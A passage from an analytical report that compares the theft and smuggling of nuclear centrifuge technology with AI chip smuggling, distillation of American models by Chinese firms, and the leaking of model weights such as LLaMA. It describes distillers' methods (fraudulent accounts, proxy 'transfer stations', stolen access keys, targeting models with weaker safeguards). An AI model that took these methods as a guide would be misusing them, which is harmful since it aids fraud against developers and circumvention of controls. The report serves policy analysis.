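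After 1996 the government could use the catch-all clause, and it did so 22 times up to 2004. About two-thirds of those cases seem to have involved Slebos. One investigator nevertheless estimated that Slebos had sent Pakistan a shipment about once a week since the early 1990s. Much of it was wire, switches, oils and filters. A Dutch investigator said that from the order books "you would think they were outfitting a hardware store". Some officials suspected that the ordinary items were there to hide important ones, but an enrichment plant would need many ordinary items too.

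In December 2005 a court in Alkmaar convicted Slebos of illegal exports to Pakistan between 1999 and 2002. It sentenced him to a year in prison, suspended eight months of it, and fined him and his companies €197,500. He remained free while he appealed.

The same court acquitted Slebos on one charge. Lewis (2006), in *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms*, cites reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that the charge concerned 10,000 centrifuge bearing parts Slebos had sent to Pakistan in 2001. He apparently did not deny sending them, but the court acquitted him because the government had not told him promptly that the catch-all clause applied. The parts fitted a type of centrifuge that Pakistan had given up by about 1985, so Western officials thought they were for Libya or Iran. Slebos denied supplying any country but Pakistan.

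Exporters are expected to know which items are listed, but for an unlisted item the government usually has to act first, and in this case it was too slow. Dutch law also did not cover deals in which the goods never entered the Netherlands. In 2004 Slebos allegedly tried to arrange such a deal, a sale of Russian aluminium tubing to Pakistan through Switzerland and Dubai. The Dutch alerted the Swiss, and the Russian company cancelled the sale, but the Netherlands could not prosecute him. The European Union extended its controls to brokers in 2009.

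### AI chips sent through third countries

Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. These chips are in one way easier to control than steel balls, because very few companies can make them. But a buyer can much more easily give an innocent reason for ordering them. A data centre in Malaysia might have a legitimate use for thousands, and a reseller there can send them on to China.

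American prosecutors have brought several large cases:

- *California, August 2025.* They charged two people whose company had allegedly sent at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Its payments came from elsewhere, including $1 million from a company in China.
- *Florida, November 2025.* They charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two further exports, of ten supercomputers and 50 separate chips. The company that bought the goods called itself an estate agency but did no property business.
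- *Texas, December 2025.* They announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, and more than $50 million had reached the company from China. The government also seized over $50 million in chips and cash.
- *New York, March 2026.* They charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other men over servers worth about $2.5 billion, sold to a company in South-East Asia. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

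Apart from the Texas pleas, the figures come from accusations that prosecutors had not yet proved when they announced them. The cases also cover only part of the trade, whose full size is uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024.

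The Florida estate agency played the same role as Slebos's fertiliser company. The New York case, if the prosecutors are right, is more like VDT's, because someone on the selling side knew where the goods were going. Singapore has treated naming a false end user as an offence in its own right. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying, in a case worth about $390 million.

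American policy changed while these cases were under way. On the day the Texas case became public, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of the chips involved, the H200, to approved customers in China. In November 2026 the government said it would tighten the restrictions again. An unlicensed export is illegal either way, but a seller may find it harder to believe that a chip is dangerous when the government keeps changing its position on it.

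A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in another country instead of importing them, much as Slebos could arrange a sale without bringing the goods home. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American rules restrict this access to overseas data centres. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Renting is safer than selling from the regulator's point of view, because a provider that discovers a disguised customer can cut off its access, whereas nobody could switch off VDT's tubes.

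### Buying a model's answers

In distillation, the buyer pays for a strong model's answers rather than for goods. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is attractive because a Chinese team pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

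Some buyers use a false identity because the sellers have excluded them. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies reportedly gained access through developer accounts, cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

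The advisory's conclusions are firmer than its evidence, and some of its dates cannot be right. It says DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The error is probably careless drafting, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers.

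| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, but without a count |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
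| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |

Anthropic produced the counts and attributions in the table, and it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls. The periods differ, so the table does not show how fast the practice has grown, and some of the exchanges may not have become training data. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, deceiving the customers as well as Anthropic. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance footage of a person, and the footage ended up with Anthropic, an American company.

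SenseTime, another Chinese company, reportedly paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A buyer like that may never need an account with the developer.

A single question from a distiller can look ordinary, as a single order from Slebos did. Developers have a better chance of seeing the pattern than export officials had, because every request passes through their own servers. But no developer can see the requests that go to its rivals. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it thought were weaker. The fertiliser company likewise turned to another supplier when it bought its lathes from Japan.

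The agencies want developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An honest customer who looks suspicious would receive worse answers and might never find out, whereas an applicant who is refused a licence knows about the refusal.

### What China and the lawyers reply

China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific.

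The ministry is right that distillation is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other, according to the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026). Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The complaint is about who is doing it, the scale, and the use of fake accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that, as of October 2026, Washington had not put any company on the Entity List, its register of foreign firms subject to special export restrictions, because of distillation.

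It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gain from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and gave as much weight to engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sokhansanj argued in July that DeepSeek, one of the strongest Chinese developers, had made only 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic had then counted. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic has counted 12.1 million in a fortnight. Z.AI has since delayed its GLM-5.5 model, and The News International blames both the American developers' new defences and the restrictions on computing. Since the two tightened together, the delay doesn't show which mattered more. Computing clearly matters a good deal, though. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, describes how DeepSeek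 tried and failed to train its V4 model on Chinese chips, then went back to Nvidia's.

### Whether distillation is theft of a model

Stealing a model means taking the model, or something that amounts to it, when it belongs to someone else and the taker has no right to it. Distillation meets some of these conditions better than others.

The distiller receives text, while the weights, code and training data stay on the developer's servers. The new model has its own weights, which somebody had to pay to train, and it falls short of the original. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing American AI on an industrial scale but acknowledged that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. By contrast, the file that leaked from Mistral's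 customer was a compressed copy of the model itself.

A developer may also lose something it never meant to sell. Many models reason at length before answering, and developers often show customers only a summary. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining the full reasoning. In September Anthropic reported that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had all extracted reasoning from Claude, including some that customers would ordinarily have seen only in summary. Extracting hidden reasoning is closer to taking a secret than to buying a product, but it does not give the distiller the model itself.

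Sokhansanj considers copyright a poor fit for a developer's claim to its model's answers, because American law does not recognise an AI system as an author and distillation does not copy the developer's code. He thinks patents fit no better. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret, and anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers. The nearest precedent he found is an appeals court decision allowing a trade secret claim over the mass copying of online insurance quotes, but those quotes came from a proprietary database, and the dispute also involved copied code.

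Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* sets out an opposing theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, taken as a whole. The owner has spent billions on it and lets people use it only through a controlled service. Buying a machine and taking it apart is generally lawful, but on this theory distillation is different because the developer never sold the model. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, told the New York Times that the law was unclear and that courts had not explicitly decided the question (Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). Anthropic's findings about hidden reasoning should help anyone who brings such a claim, since Sokhansanj himself said that such evidence would make a difference.

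The accusation against the distiller is strongest on whether it had a right to what it obtained. Breaking a website's terms of service is not usually a crime in America, but opening accounts under false names after the developer has closed the old ones may break the law against computer intrusion. Anthropic reports that some of the proxy services also use stolen credit cards and access keys, which is theft. The victims include the owners of the cards and keys, and the theft would be just as illegal whatever the buyer wanted to use the model for.

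The developer loses its lead even though it still has its model afterwards. The same is true when someone copies a weights file, which nobody doubts is theft, so the fact that the developer still has its model is no defence.

Distillation through fake accounts is therefore best described as buying a service under a false identity, sometimes with stolen money, and perhaps as theft of trade secrets when it captures the model's hidden reasoning. The label matters because a law that treated a model's answers as the developer's property would also restrict students, small companies and makers of open-weight models who had paid for those answers under their own names. Sokhansanj would rather the government target the fraudulent access.

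Better protection for the weights would not prevent distillation. Even if a developer reached SL5 and no spy, hacker or employee could ever copy the weights, it would still have to send customers answers, which are what distillers want. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had returned 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, the text would have totalled roughly 700 gigabytes, sent as ordinary customer traffic across thousands of accounts. A limit on outgoing data tight enough to stop it would have stopped paying customers' traffic too. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which it does not sell to the general public, but a developer that withheld every model in this way would have no revenue from selling access to them.

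## What a thief can do with a design and without its makers

Every kind of theft leaves the thief some work, and the amount varies a great deal. A distiller buys a model's answers and still has to train its own model on them. The Soviet Union had a description of the American bomb by June 1945 and needed four more years to build one. The work left after stealing an AI model depends partly on whether the makers' skill comes with it.

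### Skill that documents leave out

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. The Berkeley physicists who invented it published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often could not build one until they hired someone from Berkeley.

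In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They defined explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so it has to pass between people. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes these definitions. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. By "uninvention" they meant that if every designer retired without training a successor, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old papers.

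Their evidence came from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections. Physicists on the Manhattan Project at first expected that designing a bomb would be easy once they had the fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the job would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

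Designers also needed judgement that took years to acquire. According to Dennis, who draws on MacKenzie and Spinardi among others, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only 50 such people. They used computer simulations but had to know how far to trust the results. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests served to check the simulations, and designers were often happy if a test came within 25 per cent of the prediction.

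The Soviet Union had Fuchs's written descriptions of the American bomb and Britain had Fuchs himself, but Dennis writes that both countries still had to work out much of what the Americans had learned. This is weaker evidence than it looks that a design is hard to use without its makers, because both countries also had to build an industry to make plutonium, which would have delayed them whatever their design skill.

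Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test. It opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and it did not have to produce its own nuclear material. Its first two tests failed, and one left the tower that had held the device still standing. But Livermore's designers had deliberately tried unfamiliar materials and methods, so they might have succeeded if they had simply copied an existing design.

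Pakistan would be an even better test if the reports about it are true. In 1982, China reportedly gave it bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Pakistan would then have had the design and the material, and lacked only the skill. Dennis thinks the gift had little effect on how soon Pakistan had its own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one, though he notes that he is relying on news reports.

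An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s, however, showed that newcomers can work out a bomb's general plan. The laboratory wanted to know whether a small country could design a bomb from unclassified sources, so it asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to try. They produced a credible design, but they had experts to check their ideas and never had to make anything. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how, when they wanted to test something, they wrote out the experiment and sent it through an intermediary to anonymous weapons designers, who calculated what would have happened.

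Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme. It makes early failures more common, raises costs and causes delays, which give other governments time to respond.

### A centrifuge rebuilt from memory

Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, but it moves with the people who have it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, was one of about 60 German and Austrian specialists who worked on centrifuges in Soviet captivity after the Second World War. By the early 1950s the group had made the centrifuge work, which American engineers under Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia had earlier tried and failed to do.

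The Soviet authorities let Zippe leave in 1956 but did not allow him to take any documents. Bernstein reports in *Where Those Reactors and Centrifuges Came From* that Zippe reconstructed his work anyway and became a consultant to several companies, including the German firm Degussa. In 1958 and 1959 he worked at Beams's university and showed the Americans how to build his centrifuge.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, finds it amazing that this work seems to have been unclassified. He also stresses that there was little to hide, because the Soviet group's advance consisted of a few engineering details, used no special materials, and relied mostly on techniques from around 1900. Beams had money and several years but never found the right combination. Zippe knew which combination worked and had the experience to get it running again.

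Russian accounts give Zippe's colleagues more credit and describe him as a builder of prototypes. If they are right, the case is more worrying for anyone protecting secrets, because a man in a supporting role learned enough to recreate the whole machine.

In 1960 the American government recognised the danger and began to classify centrifuge work. As a foreigner, Zippe could no longer take part, so he continued his work in Germany. Wellerstein points out that the new rules bound researchers in the United States but left those in Europe freer. Copies of Zippe's American report had already gone abroad, and the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he got one from an Italian on the original distribution list. Degussa's centrifuge work passed to the West German state in 1964 and later became part of Urenco. The German documents that Khan translated at Almelo therefore drew partly on what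 Zippe had remembered.

### Libya's unused equipment

Libya had the opposite problem. It bought a great deal of equipment from Khan's network but never ran an enrichment plant.

Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used a complete weapons complex if Khan had delivered one. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had a history of buying advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Libya would also have depended on Khan for every skill it lacked, so he could have overcharged it or sold it faulty goods.

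The case is an imperfect test of skill, because Libya never received the rotating parts for its large order and gave up the programme in December 2003. Nobody knows what its engineers would have managed with a full delivery and a few more years. But they had 20 complete centrifuges of the older type from 1997 onwards, and after six years with working examples they still had no enrichment plant.

### Centrifuge programmes that needed little help

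R. Scott Kemp, a professor at MIT and former science adviser to the State Department, found that many countries had built centrifuges without a supplier to teach them, so Libya was not typical. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or controlled imports.

Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and what it takes to build a centrifuge. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies and, as he told MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

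Summaries of his count differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help. Both figures could be right, because a small team may still have had outside help, and either way the share is about two-thirds. Australia's programme began with two engineers and had three to six researchers for its first three years.

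American officials had expected the task to be much harder. An early study by the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that countries with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would take about eight years and need help from a more advanced country (summarised in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*). Kemp thinks the technical barrier was real at first but disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make centrifuges.

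His finding concerns only basic machines, and he accepts that export controls still make high-performance ones harder to get. Some of the countries that succeeded, such as Sweden and Italy, had strong engineering industries. He also thinks a state must know how to run a research programme. In his view, Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions held it back, and Iraq's may have done the same.

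MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about weapons and Kemp about centrifuges, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Dennis also describes a process that could reconcile them, in which equipment replaces skill. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but laboratories now buy a machine instead. Better machine tools presumably also reduced the skill needed to build centrifuges. A trained AI model may be the extreme case, since people can use it to produce expert work they couldn't do themselves.

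### The argument that weights are worth more

These cases suggest an argument for thinking that the theft of a model is worse than the theft of a nuclear design:

1. Stolen nuclear designs were worth little without skilled people.
2. Trained weights already contain the result of the makers' skill.
3. Running a model takes less skill than making one.
4. So stealing weights yields more, and sooner, than stealing a nuclear design did.

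The claim about nuclear designs is roughly right but too strong. Stolen papers probably saved the Soviet Union about two years, because it had physicists who could use them. Pakistan gained considerable time from Khan, who brought his own experience as well as drawings. Libya had drawings and machines but lacked people who could use them, and it gained almost nothing. According to Kemp's study, a country with good enough engineers doesn't need stolen drawings at all. A stolen design therefore helped most when a country had skilled people but had not yet solved the problem itself.

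A file of weights does not fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge very well. In their account, explicit knowledge can travel in a file because somebody has first put it into words or symbols. Nobody has done that with what a model has learned, and its developers cannot explain what most of the numbers do. In that respect the weights are like the judgement of America's 50 weapons designers, which no spy could have copied. But a computer can copy weights exactly, and the copy works as well as the original.

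The weights do not record why the developer chose one training method over another, which experiments failed, or most of the data it used. A thief with only the weights would also have to replace the software around the model, and might get less out of the model than its developer does. This software is especially important when the model works as an agent and needs tools and a way to keep track of a long task. The claim that weights contain the result of the makers' skill still holds up well, because what is missing is mostly what a developer needs to make the next model.

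Many engineers know how to run a large model, because companies serve open-weight ones to customers every day. Public software may not work immediately with a stolen closed model, because the model may have an unusual structure or its developer may have fitted it to chips that the thief does not own. Adapting the software would take skill, but a competent team could probably do it even if it could never have trained the model.

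The thief also needs chips, though far fewer than the developer needed to train the model. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each, and running the model would require additional memory for working space. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could police limits on AI research, also notes that running a model takes relatively few chips.

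A shortage of chips therefore limits how much a thief can use a model more than whether the thief can use it at all. A gang might want only a handful of copies, while a state running many thousands would take chips away from its own AI companies. Even one copy can do everything the model can do, whereas Libya's weapons programme could make nothing with 20 centrifuges.

**Improving a model without its makers.** Adapting an existing model to a new task is a common skill, since many companies do it with open-weight models. Training a successor is much harder. It takes new methods, data, experienced researchers and a lot of computing power, none of which the stolen file directly supplies. A thief without them is left with an ageing model. Stolen bomb designs have the same limitation. The Soviet Union could improve on the one it stole only because it had Khariton's team.

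A stolen model might eventually replace some of the researchers the thief lacks. Scher argues that most AI research currently needs both human experts and computing power, but that computing power alone will do once models are good enough at research. Stealing such a model would be like stealing a bomb design along with the scientists who developed it.

It is hard to tell how close current models are to that point. In autumn 2026, the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

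Stolen weights seem to become useful sooner than a stolen bomb design. Even a thief who had to adapt the software and find the chips would wait months at most, whereas the Soviet Union waited four years. Whether the thief also gains more depends on who it is. A criminal group, or a country with few AI researchers, would get something it could not have made however much it spent. A rival developer could eventually make a similar model itself, so stealing the weights would only save it time. It might gain more from learning how its competitor trains models.

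### Secrets small enough to remember

Zippe's knowledge was compact enough to remember, and it spread when he changed jobs. Many algorithmic secrets are also short enough to remember, and AI researchers can change employers much more easily than Zippe could leave the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities kept his notes, and a developer can stop a departing researcher from taking files, but neither measure does much about what a person remembers.

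Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. That is a hundred times or more the number of American bomb designers at the height of the Cold War. A company that obtains a secret method has a good chance of already employing someone who can use it, or of hiring one. Tacit knowledge is therefore likely to protect AI methods less than it protected bomb designs.

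Testing a stolen method can also take little computing hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and eight of them make up about one server.

Testing whether a method works at full size costs far more. According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in larger ones. Other methods help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

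A thief who tried such a method on one server might see almost no benefit and drop it. The most valuable part of the secret may be that the method works at scale. A developer may have spent a fortune to learn this, but an employee can pass it on in a sentence. Kurchatov valued the stolen papers partly for this kind of guidance. Beams had none until Zippe arrived, and he spent years on a machine that did not work.

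Algorithmic secrets have limited value to a thief. A method that helps only in very large training runs is of little use to someone who cannot afford one. Rivals may also discover the method independently, and Scher thinks open research might be only several months behind the frontier. The American attempt to classify the centrifuge in 1960 failed partly because others already had the knowledge, and a developer likewise cannot keep a method secret once its competitors have found it.

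### How much of the progress comes from methods

The case for guarding methods as closely as weights is stronger if the leading developers are ahead because of their methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

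A training run of 10²⁶ operations may be within a rival's reach. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 30,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Grunewald and Fist estimated a range for the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone, and 30,000 falls within it. If Kaplan is right, a well-equipped Chinese company that cannot match Claude probably lacks know-how at least as much as it lacks chips for the final training run.

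Outsiders have had trouble separating the gains that come from more computing power from those that come from better software. The research group Epoch AI estimates the share of each by comparing the trend in capabilities with the computing power that went into each model. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. If so, calculations of this kind may overstate how much computing power contributed and understate how much software did. But Kaplan was describing one company's models, and outsiders cannot easily check his claim.

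He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of what he said if developers use a great deal of computing to discover methods and much less to apply them. A thief who takes the methods then doesn't have to repeat the experiments, including all the failed ones. "Algorithmic progress" is the sum of many improvements, so no single leak would reveal all of it, which is another reason for a state to prefer an agent who stays in place.

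A country with plenty of chips and good researchers would probably gain more over a few years from a steady supply of algorithmic secrets than from one stolen model. Nearly everyone else would gain more from the weights, because weights require so little else to be useful. The countries in the first group also have the best intelligence services, so a developer that protected only its weights would leave its research open to the most capable thieves.

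Anthropic evidently thinks even a description of its research could help a competitor. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

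## Copying, resale and how long a stolen secret keeps its value

A thief who can use a stolen technology can usually pass it on too. Secondary proliferation occurs when someone who acquired a technology illicitly passes it on. Selling a machine or a cylinder of uranium gas means giving it up, but a seller can copy a drawing or a weights file and keep the original, so one theft can supply any number of buyers.

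### One centrifuge design and its owners

The centrifuges that Khan sold began as designs for Urenco. Within about 25 years, four countries with no right to them had obtained them.

| Recipient | What it received | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Design information and lists of suppliers | 1974 to 1975 |
| Iran | Designs and some components | 1987 |
| Iran | Parts for 500 centrifuges, and later drawings of a more advanced type | From 1993 |
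| Libya | Some design documents and components | January 1991 |
| Libya | 20 complete centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more | 1997 |
| Libya | Two centrifuges of the newer type, then parts for thousands | 2000 to 2003 |
| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges, with drawings and coaching | Late 1990s |

Libya's 1991 documents were part of a larger deal that fell through after the UN Security Council imposed an embargo in 1992. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where, according to the IAEA, Iranian scientists saw it and received some of it. The network could give both countries the same drawings, but each piece of equipment could go to only one of them.

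North Korea built on a small purchase. In November 2010, it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

The bomb blueprints that China reportedly gave Pakistan followed a similar route. An American official told The Washington Times (2008) that Khan had passed them to Libya. China gave them willingly, so the resale began with Khan. American officials thought the blueprints were incomplete and that Libya would probably have had a serious accident if it had tried to use them.

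Pakistan had bought centrifuge technology because it wanted a bomb. By the late 1980s, Treverton and Arms write in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, Khan was beginning to see the commercial potential of what he knew. His costs were low because Urenco's governments had paid for the original research, Pakistan had paid to turn the drawings into working machines, and the suppliers were already in place. Selling to Iran or Libya did little to weaken Pakistan against India, the rival it had built the bomb to deter. Pakistan had also never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, so it was bound by fewer commitments than Urenco's owners.

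There is no public evidence that any of Khan's customers resold the centrifuges. They could have, since each had drawings to copy.

### The files on the Tinners' computers

Much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, including information on weapon design, which the IAEA called a matter of serious concern. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computer files and documents from the Tinners, the Swiss engineers who had helped Khan supply Libya. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the files totaled more than 1,000 megabytes, about enough to fill two CDs, and that encryption made them hard to read.

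Pascal Couchepin, the Swiss president in 2008, said that the material included nuclear weapon designs, centrifuge blueprints and plans for guided missiles. According to Albright, the designs were for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in Libya's documents. Crail reports in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that Pakistan's foreign ministry denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

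The Swiss justice minister learned from his American counterpart in July 2006 that the Tinner evidence included bomb designs. On 14 November 2007 the cabinet ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the family, including all copies. Couchepin announced this in May 2008, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep such documents and that they might reach terrorists or a "non-authorised state", Swissinfo reported. One diplomat told Crail that Switzerland could keep a few CDs safe, since it safeguards billions in secret bank accounts. Others suspected that the government wanted to hide the Tinners' work for the CIA.

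*Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services (GPDel), found the cabinet's order to destroy the files disproportionate. The cabinet had not considered the risk from the bomb designs until 16 months after the justice ministry learned of them. There was no specific threat by then, and the government could still have improved the security around the files. Officials had also failed to separate the designs from the other files in time, so the cabinet had everything destroyed. The United States had suggested giving the designs to a state that could lawfully hold them, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors, but the cabinet never discussed this.

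The destruction was also incomplete. On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case came across a forgotten copy of the police report in his office's archive, with 39 binders of attachments that included bomb designs. The police had made the copy in 2006 to save the prosecutors photocopying. The archive had electronic access control and a door alarm, which might have kept a thief out, but the officials responsible for destroying the files did not know the copy was there. GPK and GPDel's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of parliament's oversight bodies, adds that two federal courts had also received copies during appeals.

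The IAEA advised in June 2009 that destroying the documents was safest once they had served their purpose, but it did not rule out keeping them for a trial. The cabinet still ordered 103 pages of bomb designs destroyed immediately, and the Federal Criminal Court objected. According to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*, the authorities destroyed the remaining copies only after the judgments in the case became final, in 2013.

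Even a complete search of Swiss offices would have found only the Swiss copies. Crail mentions reports of the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. According to Arab News, a diplomat told the Associated Press that the IAEA had known since 2005 that the network was offering a sophisticated weapon design in electronic form. HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for nuke* reports that UN officials could not rule out that someone had shared the designs before investigators found them. Investigators could not tell from the Swiss files how many other copies existed, and destroying those files may have removed clues to where the others had gone.

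An IAEA official told The Independent that "the genie is out of the bottle", but added that the design was incomplete and that a terrorist group would find it very complicated to build a bomb. Nobody has publicly shown that a later weapon came from these files, though a state that used them would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### The LLaMA leak

The Swiss government lost track of copies in its own offices, and Meta had far less chance of recovering a model that strangers were sharing online.

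On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. The weights of the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive.

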